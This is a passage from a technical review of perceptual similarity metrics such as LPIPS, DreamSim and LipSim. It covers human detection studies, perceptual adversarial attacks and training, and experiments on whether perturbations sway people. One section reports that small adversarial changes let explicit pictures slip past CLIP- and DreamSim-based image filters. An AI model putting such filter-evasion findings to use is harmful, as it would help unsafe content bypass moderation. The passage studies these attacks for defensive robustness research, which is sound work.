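Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS by averaging its distances for each attack and bound, then comparing the averages with the detection rates. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and nearly as high with ResNet-50. Even an untrained network predicted people's answers better than L2 distance did.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare attacks that pixel norms measure very differently. A recoloured picture and one with added speckle may have similar LPIPS distances and similar detection rates, while their L2 distances are far apart. But part of the correlation arises because each attack appears at three strengths, and almost any metric gives a higher score to a stronger version of the same attack. Ranking different attacks is harder, and the single correlation combines both kinds of ranking.

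The correlation of 0.94 also describes averages, which can be predictable even when individual images are not. Seven attacks at three bounds make 21 groups, with about 133 pairs in each. Suppose LPIPS tracks the differences between groups perfectly but doesn't predict which pairs within a group are easier to notice. If the correlation across single pairs were only 0.3, averaging 133 pairs per group would raise it to about 0.96, because the differences between pairs within a group would mostly cancel out. The true correlation for single pairs may well exceed 0.3, but we can't infer that from the 0.94.

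A detection rate of 39% could likewise mean that each pair had a 39% chance of being noticed, or that everyone noticed the change in 39% of pairs and nobody noticed it in the rest. The average LPIPS distance could be the same in both cases. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the photograph could pick one where the change is invisible. A defender who promises that all changes within the bound are invisible would be wrong about more than a third of the photographs.

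Even the averages don't determine a threshold very precisely. The 21 detection rates have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.94, a straight line through the data would typically miss a group's rate by about 6 points, which is a large error if the aim is to keep detection below 10%. A correlation also stays the same when every LPIPS score is rescaled, so it can't by itself identify the score at which people begin to notice changes. Finding that score for a single image would require many judgements of the image at several perturbation strengths, as in the experiments that measure grating thresholds.

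### Thirty-four metrics take a vision test

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 image and video metrics on the kinds of test patterns that vision scientists show people, including patches of stripes on a plain grey field and the same patches on top of a masking pattern. In each test, the metric compared an image containing the test pattern with one that lacked it.

Their alignment score measures whether a metric's output rises with visibility. In a closely related procedure, Cai and colleagues take the human threshold for each condition, such as each stripe width, and create patterns at contrasts from half to twice that threshold. They then compute the rank correlation between these multiples and the metric's output across all the conditions. A perfect metric would score 1, because its output would be higher for every pattern at twice its threshold than for any pattern at half its threshold.

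Raw contrast fails this test because thresholds vary so much with stripe width. For the desktop screen thresholds calculated earlier, ten-pixel stripes at twice their threshold are visible at about 1.2% contrast, while one-pixel stripes at half their threshold are invisible at about 10%. A metric based on contrast alone would give the invisible stripes a far higher score.

The table shows results for seven of the 34 metrics. PSNR-Y is the L2 distance between brightness values, expressed on a logarithmic scale, so it serves as a pixel-norm baseline. MS-SSIM applies SSIM to the image at several sizes. HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP explicitly model early human vision. The first three columns of results are alignment scores, where higher is better, and the last is an error, where lower is better.

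| Metric | Detection on a plain field | Masking by aligned stripes | Masking by noise | Error in matching visible contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR-Y | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
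| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

SSIM's score of 0.06 on detection fits the striped example above. Hammou and colleagues found that SSIM responds most strongly to fine patterns, whereas people are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness. MS-SSIM, which compares images at several sizes, largely corrects this and scores 0.68.

LPIPS predicts masking very well without having been trained on masking experiments. It even reproduces the dipper effect, although the dip comes at a higher contrast than in people. On plain fields it responds most to patterns of intermediate fineness, as people do, but its response peaks at a different fineness than theirs. Its detection score of 0.39 is slightly worse than the pixel-norm baseline's.

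These results help explain why LPIPS did so well in the same-or-different study. Most photographs contain a lot of texture, so a metric that accounts for masking has a large advantage over L2. The weakness matters more for a perturbation in a clear sky, on a white wall or around the printed bubbles of a ballot, because LPIPS gives little guidance on whether people can detect a faint pattern on a nearly uniform background.

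ColorVideoVDP's score of 0.89 on detection mainly shows that the program correctly applies Ashraf and colleagues' formula for contrast sensitivity. Its designers built it on that formula, and Hammou and colleagues used the same formula to supply the human thresholds. The masking tests use separate human data, and there ColorVideoVDP scores 0.70 and 0.57, below LPIPS with AlexNet on both. HDR-VDP-3 does well on all three alignment tests, but its developers have used similar stimuli to calibrate it.

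Adding a learned component to a model of vision can undo the model's advantages. Two later versions of ColorVideoVDP use machine learning to predict overall image quality. One scores 0.67 on detection and the other only 0.26.

None of the 34 metrics reproduced contrast constancy, in which a pattern's fineness affects how strong it looks near the visibility threshold but not once it is clearly visible. Metrics with no spatial processing, such as PSNR-Y, treat all stripe widths alike, which is right at high contrast but wrong near the threshold. Metrics that weight patterns by contrast sensitivity have the opposite problem.

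Colour causes further errors. When Hammou and colleagues used grey, red–green and yellow–violet patterns that people had matched for apparent contrast, LPIPS generally gave the coloured ones higher scores. An LPIPS budget would therefore restrict colour changes more tightly than equally noticeable changes in brightness.

Hammou and colleagues also had to assume a viewing distance. Most metrics, including LPIPS, accept only pixel values, so they treated the images as if they had about 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. An LPIPS score stays the same when a viewer leans towards the screen, even though the difference between two images may then become visible. ColorVideoVDP and HDR-VDP can account for the size and brightness of the display.

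### Larger networks show the same pattern

A newer network might do better than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Cai and colleagues ran nine tests on 45 models, including DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Most were large image encoders, which are trained on huge collections of pictures and reused for many tasks. The researchers measured the angle between a model's outputs for two images, without training the model further.

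The encoders agreed best with people on masking. One version of DINOv2 scored 0.95 on both masking tests, higher than ColorVideoVDP's 0.74 and 0.76 in the same study. The best encoder scored only 0.59 on detecting grey stripes, while comparing the raw pixels by the same angle scored 0.47. On matching visible contrast, raw pixels had an error of 0.27, and only one encoder had a lower error, by less than 0.01.

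Cai and colleagues suggest that this contrast arises because natural photographs contain many overlapping textures, from which a network can learn about masking during training, but few barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds. The researchers stress that their method finds correlations and can't show what caused them, but the explanation would also fit the results for LPIPS.

Larger models and better classifiers weren't reliably closer to human vision, so a metric's designer can't assume that a more capable network will predict visibility better. Two versions of OpenCLIP with the same architecture but different training data scored 0.40 and 0.88 on masking by aligned stripes. DreamSim uses encoders from the same families, but neither study tested it, and adjusting it to match human choices may have changed how it responds to faint patterns.

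Alignment scores also depend on the test setup. ColorVideoVDP scored 0.89 for detecting grey stripes in Hammou and colleagues' test but 0.55 in Cai and colleagues' test, although both compared it with the same formula. The later test used much larger images and a dimmer background. Comparing metrics within one study is more informative than comparing scores between the two studies.

### Reading a pixel budget in LPIPS

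Many papers that limit perturbations by a pixel norm also report LPIPS, but a given pixel budget does not correspond to a single LPIPS score. In *RAID*, the standard deviation of LPIPS scores across images at a budget of 8/255 was nearly as large as their average.

The comparisons in *VeilLens* show what an average over a whole picture can hide. The paper tests ways to stop AI models from working out where a photograph was taken, including two adversarial attacks, MM-PGD and GeoShield, and methods that visibly edit the picture. The table gives the average scores over 500 street scenes. A higher SSIM or a lower LPIPS means that the images are more alike.

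| Change to the photograph | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy blur over any text | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| MM-PGD attack | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Editing out clues to the location | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Replacing 10% of pixels at random | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| GeoShield attack | 0.85 | 0.27 |

Blurring the text gets the lowest LPIPS score, although a viewer who looked at a shop sign would notice at once. Text takes up little of a street scene, so blurring it barely affects the average. A visible change that matters to the content can therefore get a low score. The metrics also rank changes differently, since replacing random pixels is a smaller change than editing out the clues according to SSIM but a larger one according to LPIPS. The table has no human detection rates, so it can't show which ranking is right.

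Averaging over many photographs also hides variation. For the edits that remove clues, the mean LPIPS score was 0.11 but the median was 0.07, because a minority of heavily edited pictures raised the mean. Finding out whether changes are noticeable requires the scores of those pictures or, better, people's judgements of them.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes its perturbations at 8/255 as similar in LPIPS to cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it. This comparison is easier to interpret than a bare score, but it may make the attack sound less visible than it is. LPIPS can respond strongly to small shifts that people hardly notice, which is why other researchers developed a shift-tolerant version. If LPIPS overstates how visible the crop is, speckle with the same score could be easier to see than the crop.

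## Do learned metrics hold up when an attacker optimises against them?

LPIPS reached a correlation of 0.94 with human detection rates on a fixed collection of altered photographs. An attacker can instead search for a change that the metric scores wrongly. The search is easy because the metric is a neural network, so the attacker can follow its gradients. LPIPS and DreamSim fail badly under such a search. Researchers have since built more robust metrics, some of which also agree better with people on unaltered images, but the researchers train and test these metrics with pixel norms.

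### How attacks stay inside an LPIPS bound

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the neural perceptual threat model, which allows an attacker to use any image x′ whose LPIPS distance from the original x is at most ε. The network that measures the distance can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier under attack.

An attacker can easily stay within a pixel budget, for example by clipping every value that has moved too far under L∞. An LPIPS bound has no such rule because a network determines which images are allowed. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore designed PPGD and LPA, the two attacks from their detection study, to handle this bound. Both try to raise the classifier's score for some wrong label above its score for the right one.

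Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) repeats three steps.

1. It approximates the metric near the current image with a Jacobian, J, a table of how fast each activation in the LPIPS network changes as each pixel value changes. A small change δ then has an LPIPS size of about ‖Jδ‖₂.
2. Among all changes of a set LPIPS size, it picks the one that should help the attack most. If g is the gradient of the attack's objective, this change points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.
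3. If the new image is outside the bound, it moves the image back to the edge, which is called projection.

For example, an image might have two pixels, with LPIPS ten times as sensitive to the first as to the second and the classifier equally sensitive to both. Then J has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, g is (1, 1), and (JᵀJ)⁻¹g is (0.01, 1). PPGD changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first, whereas an ordinary L2 attack would change both equally. The formula therefore steers the attack towards changes that barely affect the metric. If people notice those changes, the attack exploits an error in the metric; otherwise, it is the kind of attack the threat model is meant to cover.

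The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead. It searches for the image that maximises

attack objective − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance outside it, so the search can leave the allowed set temporarily. LPA begins with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of search ends outside the bound. After five rounds, it projects any image that is still outside.

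These details strongly affect the measured robustness. With a bound of 0.5 on the distance computed with AlexNet, one classifier kept 45.2% accuracy against PPGD with one projection method, 28.7% with another, and 2.4% against LPA. When the distance was computed from the classifier's own features, accuracy against LPA was 53.8%, even though Laidlaw and colleagues had adjusted the bound for the difference in scale. A claim of robustness within an LPIPS distance is therefore incomplete without the name of the network, and testing with a weak attack can badly overstate robustness.

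### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training in which the altered images are meant to stay within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original training images. PAT generates them with a faster version of LPA that skips the final projection, so some fall slightly outside that bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that this would protect a classifier against attacks it had never seen. They tested it on ImageNet-100 with the L∞, L2, JPEG, pixel-moving and recolouring attacks from their detection study. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly at the study's medium bounds. An image counts towards the "all five" column only if the classifier labels it correctly under all five attacks.

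| Training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 31.1 | 1.6 |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 2.4 |

This was a large improvement in 2021. The AlexNet version of PAT was as accurate as L2 training on unaltered images and twice as accurate against the five attacks, without training on any of them. LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of change that are about equally noticeable, so one moderate bound covers them all, whereas an L2 ball would have to be huge to do so.

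The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. The version of PAT that used the classifier's own features withstood all four attacks on 21.9% of images. A classifier trained directly on the worst of those four attacks reached 21.4% and was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but took four times as long to train.

The last column of the table shows that PAT almost completely failed to defend the set it was designed for. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as reducing accuracy to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible", but people in their own study noticed its changes three times as often as PPGD's at the same bound. Part of LPA's strength therefore comes from using more visible changes. When PPGD's bound was doubled to make the two about equally visible, LPA still had a smaller advantage, succeeding 98.4% of the time against classifiers trained to resist them, compared with 91.8% for PPGD.

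Later training methods did better. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) combines PAT with variation regularisation, a penalty on how much a classifier's internal features vary across altered versions of one image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under LPA at a bound of 0.5 from 9.8% to 30.8%, reported as state of the art. In one setting, it also raised accuracy against the pixel-moving attack from 5.8% to 44.9%, but lowered it by about 7 points against L∞ and L2 attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) included both perceptual attacks in a wider benchmark. However, a better score against LPA shows only that the classifier is more stable within an LPIPS ball, not that the ball contains the right images.

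### Overturning a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, attacked the metrics using human judgements collected for LPIPS, in which people chose which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. To avoid close calls, Ghildyal and Liu kept only the 12,227 cases in which all five people had made the same choice. They then altered the chosen version until the metric scored the other one as closer.

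The main attack could change each colour value by less than 4 steps out of 255. The table shows how often it reversed a choice the metric had originally got right. The last column, calculated from the reported counts, gives the share of all cases in which the metric still agreed with people.

| Metric | Agreement before the attack | Correct choices overturned | Agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 80% | 24% | 61% |
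| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% |

DISTS is a learned metric designed to tolerate small distortions and differences in texture, so a metric built from network features need not be fragile. But DISTS was much less robust to an attack that changed a single pixel, which reversed 67% of its correct choices and 82% of those made by LPIPS with AlexNet. The attack needed only the metric's scores, not access to the network.

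An attacker may be able to fool a metric without seeing its scores. Ghildyal and Liu altered images using only LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested other metrics on them. The strongest combination of moving pixels and changing their values reversed 43% of the correct choices by LPIPS with VGG and 12% of those by L2. Far fewer attacks transferred on a second dataset where people's preferences were also strong, at most about 11% for any metric.

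The evidence that people wouldn't notice these changes is indirect. Ghildyal and Liu inspected the images themselves and reported the average size of the changes, which was 1.3 steps for the main attack on LPIPS with AlexNet. At an L∞ budget of 4 steps, people in the detection study noticed 11% of attacks on photographs, so most of these changes would probably be hard to see. Even if people notice the change, the test is valid as long as they still choose the same version as closer, which seems likely after such a small change because they had been unanimous.

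### Two errors with different consequences

Suppose a specification requires a classifier to keep its answer for every image within a set distance of the original under a learned metric. If the metric scores an invisible change as larger than that distance, the specification doesn't cover the changed image, so a classifier could pass the test and still fail on an image that looks identical to the original.

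If the metric gives a small score to a visible change, keeping the score within the bound doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible. As with pixel norms, the specification then requires a wrong answer only if the change also alters the image's category.

The attacks in the table make metrics wrongly score a faint change as large, and DreamSim is an even clearer case. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) altered 500 photographs by an L2 distance of at most 1. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 averages about two thirds of a brightness step per colour value. The typical DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered version rose to about 0.6, a score it normally gives to pictures of different things.

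*R-LPIPS*, by an overlapping team, makes a similar claim about LPIPS on weaker evidence. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes within an L∞ distance of 0.05 and pushed the LPIPS score above 0.5 for nearly every ImageNet-100 photograph. They treat 0.5 as the point at which people see a difference and 0.05 as nearly imperceptible. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the detection study found no sharp threshold at 0.5, and 0.05 is almost 13 steps, well above the 8 steps at which people noticed 39% of attacks. Many of these changes may have been visible, in which case the high scores were correct.

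To test for the opposite error, Ghildyal and Liu reversed their attack and altered the version that people had found less similar. LPIPS with AlexNet then scored that version as the closer one in 60% of the cases it had originally got right. The changes again averaged about 1.3 steps. The result shows that a slight alteration can make the metric understate an obvious distortion, but not that it can bring the score close to zero, because the attack only had to close the gap between the two versions' scores, which averaged 0.17.

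This error can let explicit pictures past an image filter. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built a filter that gives each new picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. One version, which measured similarity with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, matched 91.6% of explicit pictures to other explicit ones. After an attack within 8/255, it matched 89% of them to safe pictures. The DreamSim version did so for 84%. Nobody asked people to label the attacked pictures, but a change of 8 steps is very unlikely to hide what an explicit picture shows.

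The two errors also help different attackers. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture benefits from an invisible change that moves the score in whichever direction gets the picture past the filter. An algorithm that tests a classifier within a perceptual bound benefits from visible changes with low scores, because they allow it a wider range of changes. PPGD's formula automatically favours such changes, so the bound is least reliable where PPGD searches most intensively.

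### Repairing the metric

Ghazanfari and colleagues built R-LPIPS by applying adversarial training to LPIPS. They left AlexNet unchanged and refitted only the weight of each channel, altering one of the distorted patches at every training step to make the metric choose wrongly. Averaged over six kinds of distortion, agreement with people fell only slightly, from 69.8% to 69.2%. Agreement under attack at 8/255 rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%.

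Even these figures probably overstate how robust both metrics are. Ghildyal and Liu had overturned most of LPIPS's correct choices with changes half as large, which suggests that the attack used to test R-LPIPS was weak. When Croce and colleagues tested R-LPIPS with a stronger attack at 4/255, its agreement with people on the same kind of patches fell to 7%.

The *R-LPIPS* paper also replaces LPIPS with R-LPIPS in LPA. With the bound still at 0.5, a PAT classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 9.8% to 0.2%. Ghazanfari and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger attack. But R-LPIPS gives much lower scores to the same changes, so a bound of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. Without a detection study, we can't tell whether the attack became more efficient or its changes became more visible.

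Croce and colleagues started from CLIP and retrained the whole image encoder, rather than a few weights, on ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255. One method, FARE, keeps the features of an attacked picture close to those the original CLIP gives the clean picture, and needs no labels. Another, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures to their category names. The metric compares two pictures by the angle between their features.

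The table compares the metrics' agreement with people before and after an attack at 4/255 on the reference picture. NIGHTS is DreamSim's dataset of whole scenes, and BAPPS contains the small distorted patches used for LPIPS. All the figures come from tests by Croce and colleagues.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
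| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE), adjusted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Here, adversarial training made the metric agree better with people, though it also made the encoders less accurate at classifying unaltered images, as it usually does. Croce and colleagues suggest that agreement improved because the training discards fine features that mean nothing to people and leaves shapes and objects, which people also rely on. The FARE version was also a much better filter, still matching 75% of explicit pictures to explicit ones after an attack at 8/255.

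In the last column, even the best metric agrees with people on only 30% of the attacked patches, below the 50% expected from guessing. The repairs are therefore weakest on BAPPS, which compares distortions of a single patch. That is closer to what a visibility specification has to measure than the comparisons of clearly different scenes in NIGHTS.

All the attacked scores depend on the assumption that people would make the same choice after the attack as before. Ordinary robustness tests rely on a similar assumption when they copy the original image's label to the attacked image. The assumption is safe for two clearly different scenes, but less so for two faintly distorted patches, where 4 steps of added noise might change which looks closer.

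### Is LipSim's guarantee circular?

LipSim replaces these tests with a proof. It compares pictures through a network f that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Ghazanfari and colleagues built the network from layers that each have this property, trained it to imitate DreamSim's features, and then adjusted it to match the human choices in NIGHTS. A final step scales each list of features to length 1. The distance d between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it runs from 0 to 2.

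The proof is short. For lists of length 1, the cosine is their inner product, so changing x₁ to x₁ + δ changes its distance from x₂ by the inner product of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁) with f(x₂). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which here are at most ‖δ‖₂ and exactly 1. Therefore

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

A similar argument gives a guarantee for choices between two pictures. Suppose the reference x is closer to x₁ than to x₀ by a margin M. A change to x cannot reverse the choice if its L2 size is below M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. With a margin of 0.1 and features 0.4 apart, no change with an L2 size below 0.25 can reverse the choice.

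The version of LipSim with the strongest certificates agrees with people on 82.9% of unaltered NIGHTS cases, against DreamSim's 96.2%. The proof covers 66.4% of cases at an L2 distance of 36/255 but only 23.5% at 108/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could reach the larger distance by changing one colour value by 108 steps or every value by about a quarter of a step. Actual attacks do less damage than the certificates allow for. In the team's own tests, a version that agreed with people on 85.6% of unaltered cases still agreed on 72.2% under attack at an L2 distance of 2, while DreamSim fell to 0.9%.

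The guarantee is stated in a pixel norm, even though learned metrics replaced pixel norms because those match perception poorly. This isn't mathematically circular, because the proof assumes only that the network is 1-Lipschitz, not that L2 distance measures visibility. A change of very small L2 size therefore can't make the score jump. This rules out attacks like the one that pushed DreamSim to 0.6 with very slight changes, provided the changes are small enough in L2. The pixel norm only has to identify some changes that are too small to matter, which is much easier than ranking all changes by visibility.

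For two lists of length 1, d equals half the squared distance between them, so the LipSim distance between a picture and its altered version is at most ‖δ‖₂²/2. This bound is 0.5 when the L2 distance is 1 and reaches 2, the largest possible LipSim distance, when the L2 distance is 2. For larger L2 distances, the bound rules nothing out. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of about 12 on the same photograph.

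The guarantee also doesn't establish that LipSim's original scores are right. A network that gave every picture the same features would meet the guarantee while scoring all pictures as identical. The guarantee does stop a slight extra change from hiding much of an obvious distortion, but only if LipSim gave the distortion a high score in the first place. It doesn't cover a sideways shift of one pixel, which is a large change in L2. The argument becomes circular only if someone uses the certificate as evidence that LipSim matches human vision. That evidence has to come from people, and in LipSim's case it consists of their choices between clearly different scenes.

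Robust CLIP's dependence on pixel norms is less obvious. It is trained to ignore every change within 4/255, although people can see some of those changes on a plain background. This training may make the metric less sensitive to faint patterns that people can see, and its agreement scores on NIGHTS wouldn't reveal that.

### Searching for a metric's mistakes

A metric's agreement with people on a fixed dataset doesn't predict these failures. LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people on 92% of the unanimous cases and DISTS on 91%, but the same attack reduced those figures to 20% and 72%. A fixed dataset contains only the distortions its designers thought of, and two metrics can agree on all of those but disagree widely on others. Vision scientists have therefore developed tests that use optimisation to find the images on which a metric is most likely to be wrong, then show those images to people.

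Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced one such test, maximum differentiation, in 2008. It compares two metrics, such as L2 and SSIM. The experimenter starts with a distorted photograph and searches among all images at the same L2 distance from the original for those with the highest and lowest SSIM. If people see one of these two images as clearly worse, L2 is wrong about this pair, because it rates them as equally different from the original. The experimenter then swaps the roles, holding SSIM constant and searching for the highest and lowest L2 distance. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the method is closely related to their attacks, which also optimise one quantity while using a metric to constrain another.

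The method is efficient because a single pair of images can show that a metric is wrong, just as one photograph with two unequal thresholds did for the pixel norms. Measuring a correlation takes hundreds of ordinary pairs and can still fail to reveal the error.

Eigen-distortions, which Alexander Berardino and colleagues introduced in 2017, test one metric at a time near the threshold of visibility. They use the same Jacobian, J, as PPGD. For a given photograph, the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the patterns that the metric predicts will be most and least noticeable at equal L2 size. In the two-pixel example, the most noticeable pattern changes only the first pixel and the least noticeable changes only the second. The metric predicts that the change to the second pixel must be ten times as large for people to notice it. The experimenter measures people's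 thresholds for both patterns and compares the ratio with the prediction.

Berardino and colleagues found that simple models of early vision, which include the kind of division that explains masking, predicted people's thresholds much better than VGG, a standard image classifier also used in LPIPS. This is consistent with the poor results of LPIPS on faint gratings. It also points to a danger for a perceptual threat model, because PPGD can add a lot of the pattern that the metric treats as least noticeable and stay within the bound, even if people find that pattern easy to see.

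Eigen-distortions can't show how a metric behaves under large perturbations, because they are computed from the Jacobian, which describes only very small changes. Maximum differentiation can test large perturbations, but its search may miss the worst pair of images. Each new metric also needs new images and new human judgements, because images that expose one network's mistakes may not expose another's.

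## Do adversarial perturbations influence people?

Robustness tests rely on the assumption that people would give an altered image its original label. Even when they would, the perturbation may still affect them. If an attacker alters a photograph of a vase to make a network classify it as a cat, a person might still call it a vase but find it slightly more cat-like than the original. Several experiments have found such effects. They are far smaller than the effects on networks, and some appear only when people have very little time or must choose between two nearly identical pictures.

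### Brief displays and flipped perturbations

Attackers can't compute gradients for a brain, but a perturbation that fools several networks often fools another network it wasn't designed against. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such perturbations also affect people. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks, each with an extra first layer that blurred the parts of the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

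Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs about 14 degrees of visual angle wide. Each appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Participants then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at that speed even on unaltered photographs, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer can change some of their choices. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. The researchers wanted the perturbations to be strong enough to notice, but judged that a person with unlimited time would still name the right category.

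Any added noise might cause mistakes simply by degrading the image. The control was therefore the same perturbation, flipped upside down before it was added to its photograph. Flipping leaves the perturbation's size unchanged under every pixel norm, but it no longer lines up with the objects in the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks held back for testing between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

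People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. The difference was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), according to a later study by many of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the spread between participants, was 0.66, usually considered a medium effect. Not everyone showed the effect. The 38 people produced 91 sets of results for the three pairs of categories, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them.

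In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time. Damage to the picture can't easily explain this, since it wouldn't make an aeroplane look more like a dog than like a cat.

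The flipped control is weaker evidence when one of the answers is correct. An upright perturbation may hide the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, while the flipped version hides something else. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbations, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. They concede that hidden detail may account for part of the original effect.

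### Guessing what the machine answered

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) set no time limit and used images that other researchers had made to fool networks, without human vision in mind. Most of its experiments used "fooling images", patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a round golden blob that it labels a bagel. Participants were asked to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. When they chose between that label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

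The agreement seemed to hold in harder versions of the task. When participants could choose from all 48 labels in the set, 88% of them agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. The figure was 90% when the instructions were just "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that these percentages are a poor measure of how strongly people agreed with the machine. A person who guesses at random among 48 labels on 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant in the 48-label experiments matched the machine on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335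 participants matched it on half of them.

The same reanalysis gives average agreement for the experiments on altered images, which are closer to ordinary adversarial examples.

| Images | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with some pixels changed | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a visible patch of noise in a corner | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an adversarial surface texture | 60% | 50% |

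In the digit experiment, participants could not choose the original digit, so their answers showed only what else the image resembled. The corner patches sometimes look like small versions of the object the network identifies, which may explain the higher agreement.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out what people were relying on. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network classifies it as a volcano. When the other labels are random, people may choose "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange. The researchers replaced the random labels with ones that fitted the visible features, in this case "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 categories available. In another experiment,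 people agreed with the networks only at chance on noise-like images that the researchers had generated themselves.

The two teams disagree mainly about what the data mean. Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably didn't recognise the objects, and compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog. Dujmović and colleagues call the participants' answers educated guesses based on superficial features. On either account, participants could see the features they were using, so the experiments can't show whether a faint perturbation influences anyone. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the well-known altered image of a panda, even if they had to choose.

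### Small budgets and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named category. The researchers ran three main experiments because each design had a weakness that another could address.

In the first comparison, both pictures showed, for example, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that the picture showed a cat, and the other made them less confident. People tended to choose the picture that networks classified more confidently, but they might have done so because it looked sharper.

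The second experiment used photographs of something other than a cat, such as a vase. One version of each photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping makes the two perturbations comparable, but a separate test found that the unflipped versions looked more distorted. People might therefore have chosen a picture because it looked more distorted, although the researchers report further evidence against this.

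The third experiment addresses this objection. People saw two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same one for both questions, and so would match the networks on only one. Instead, people's choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted.

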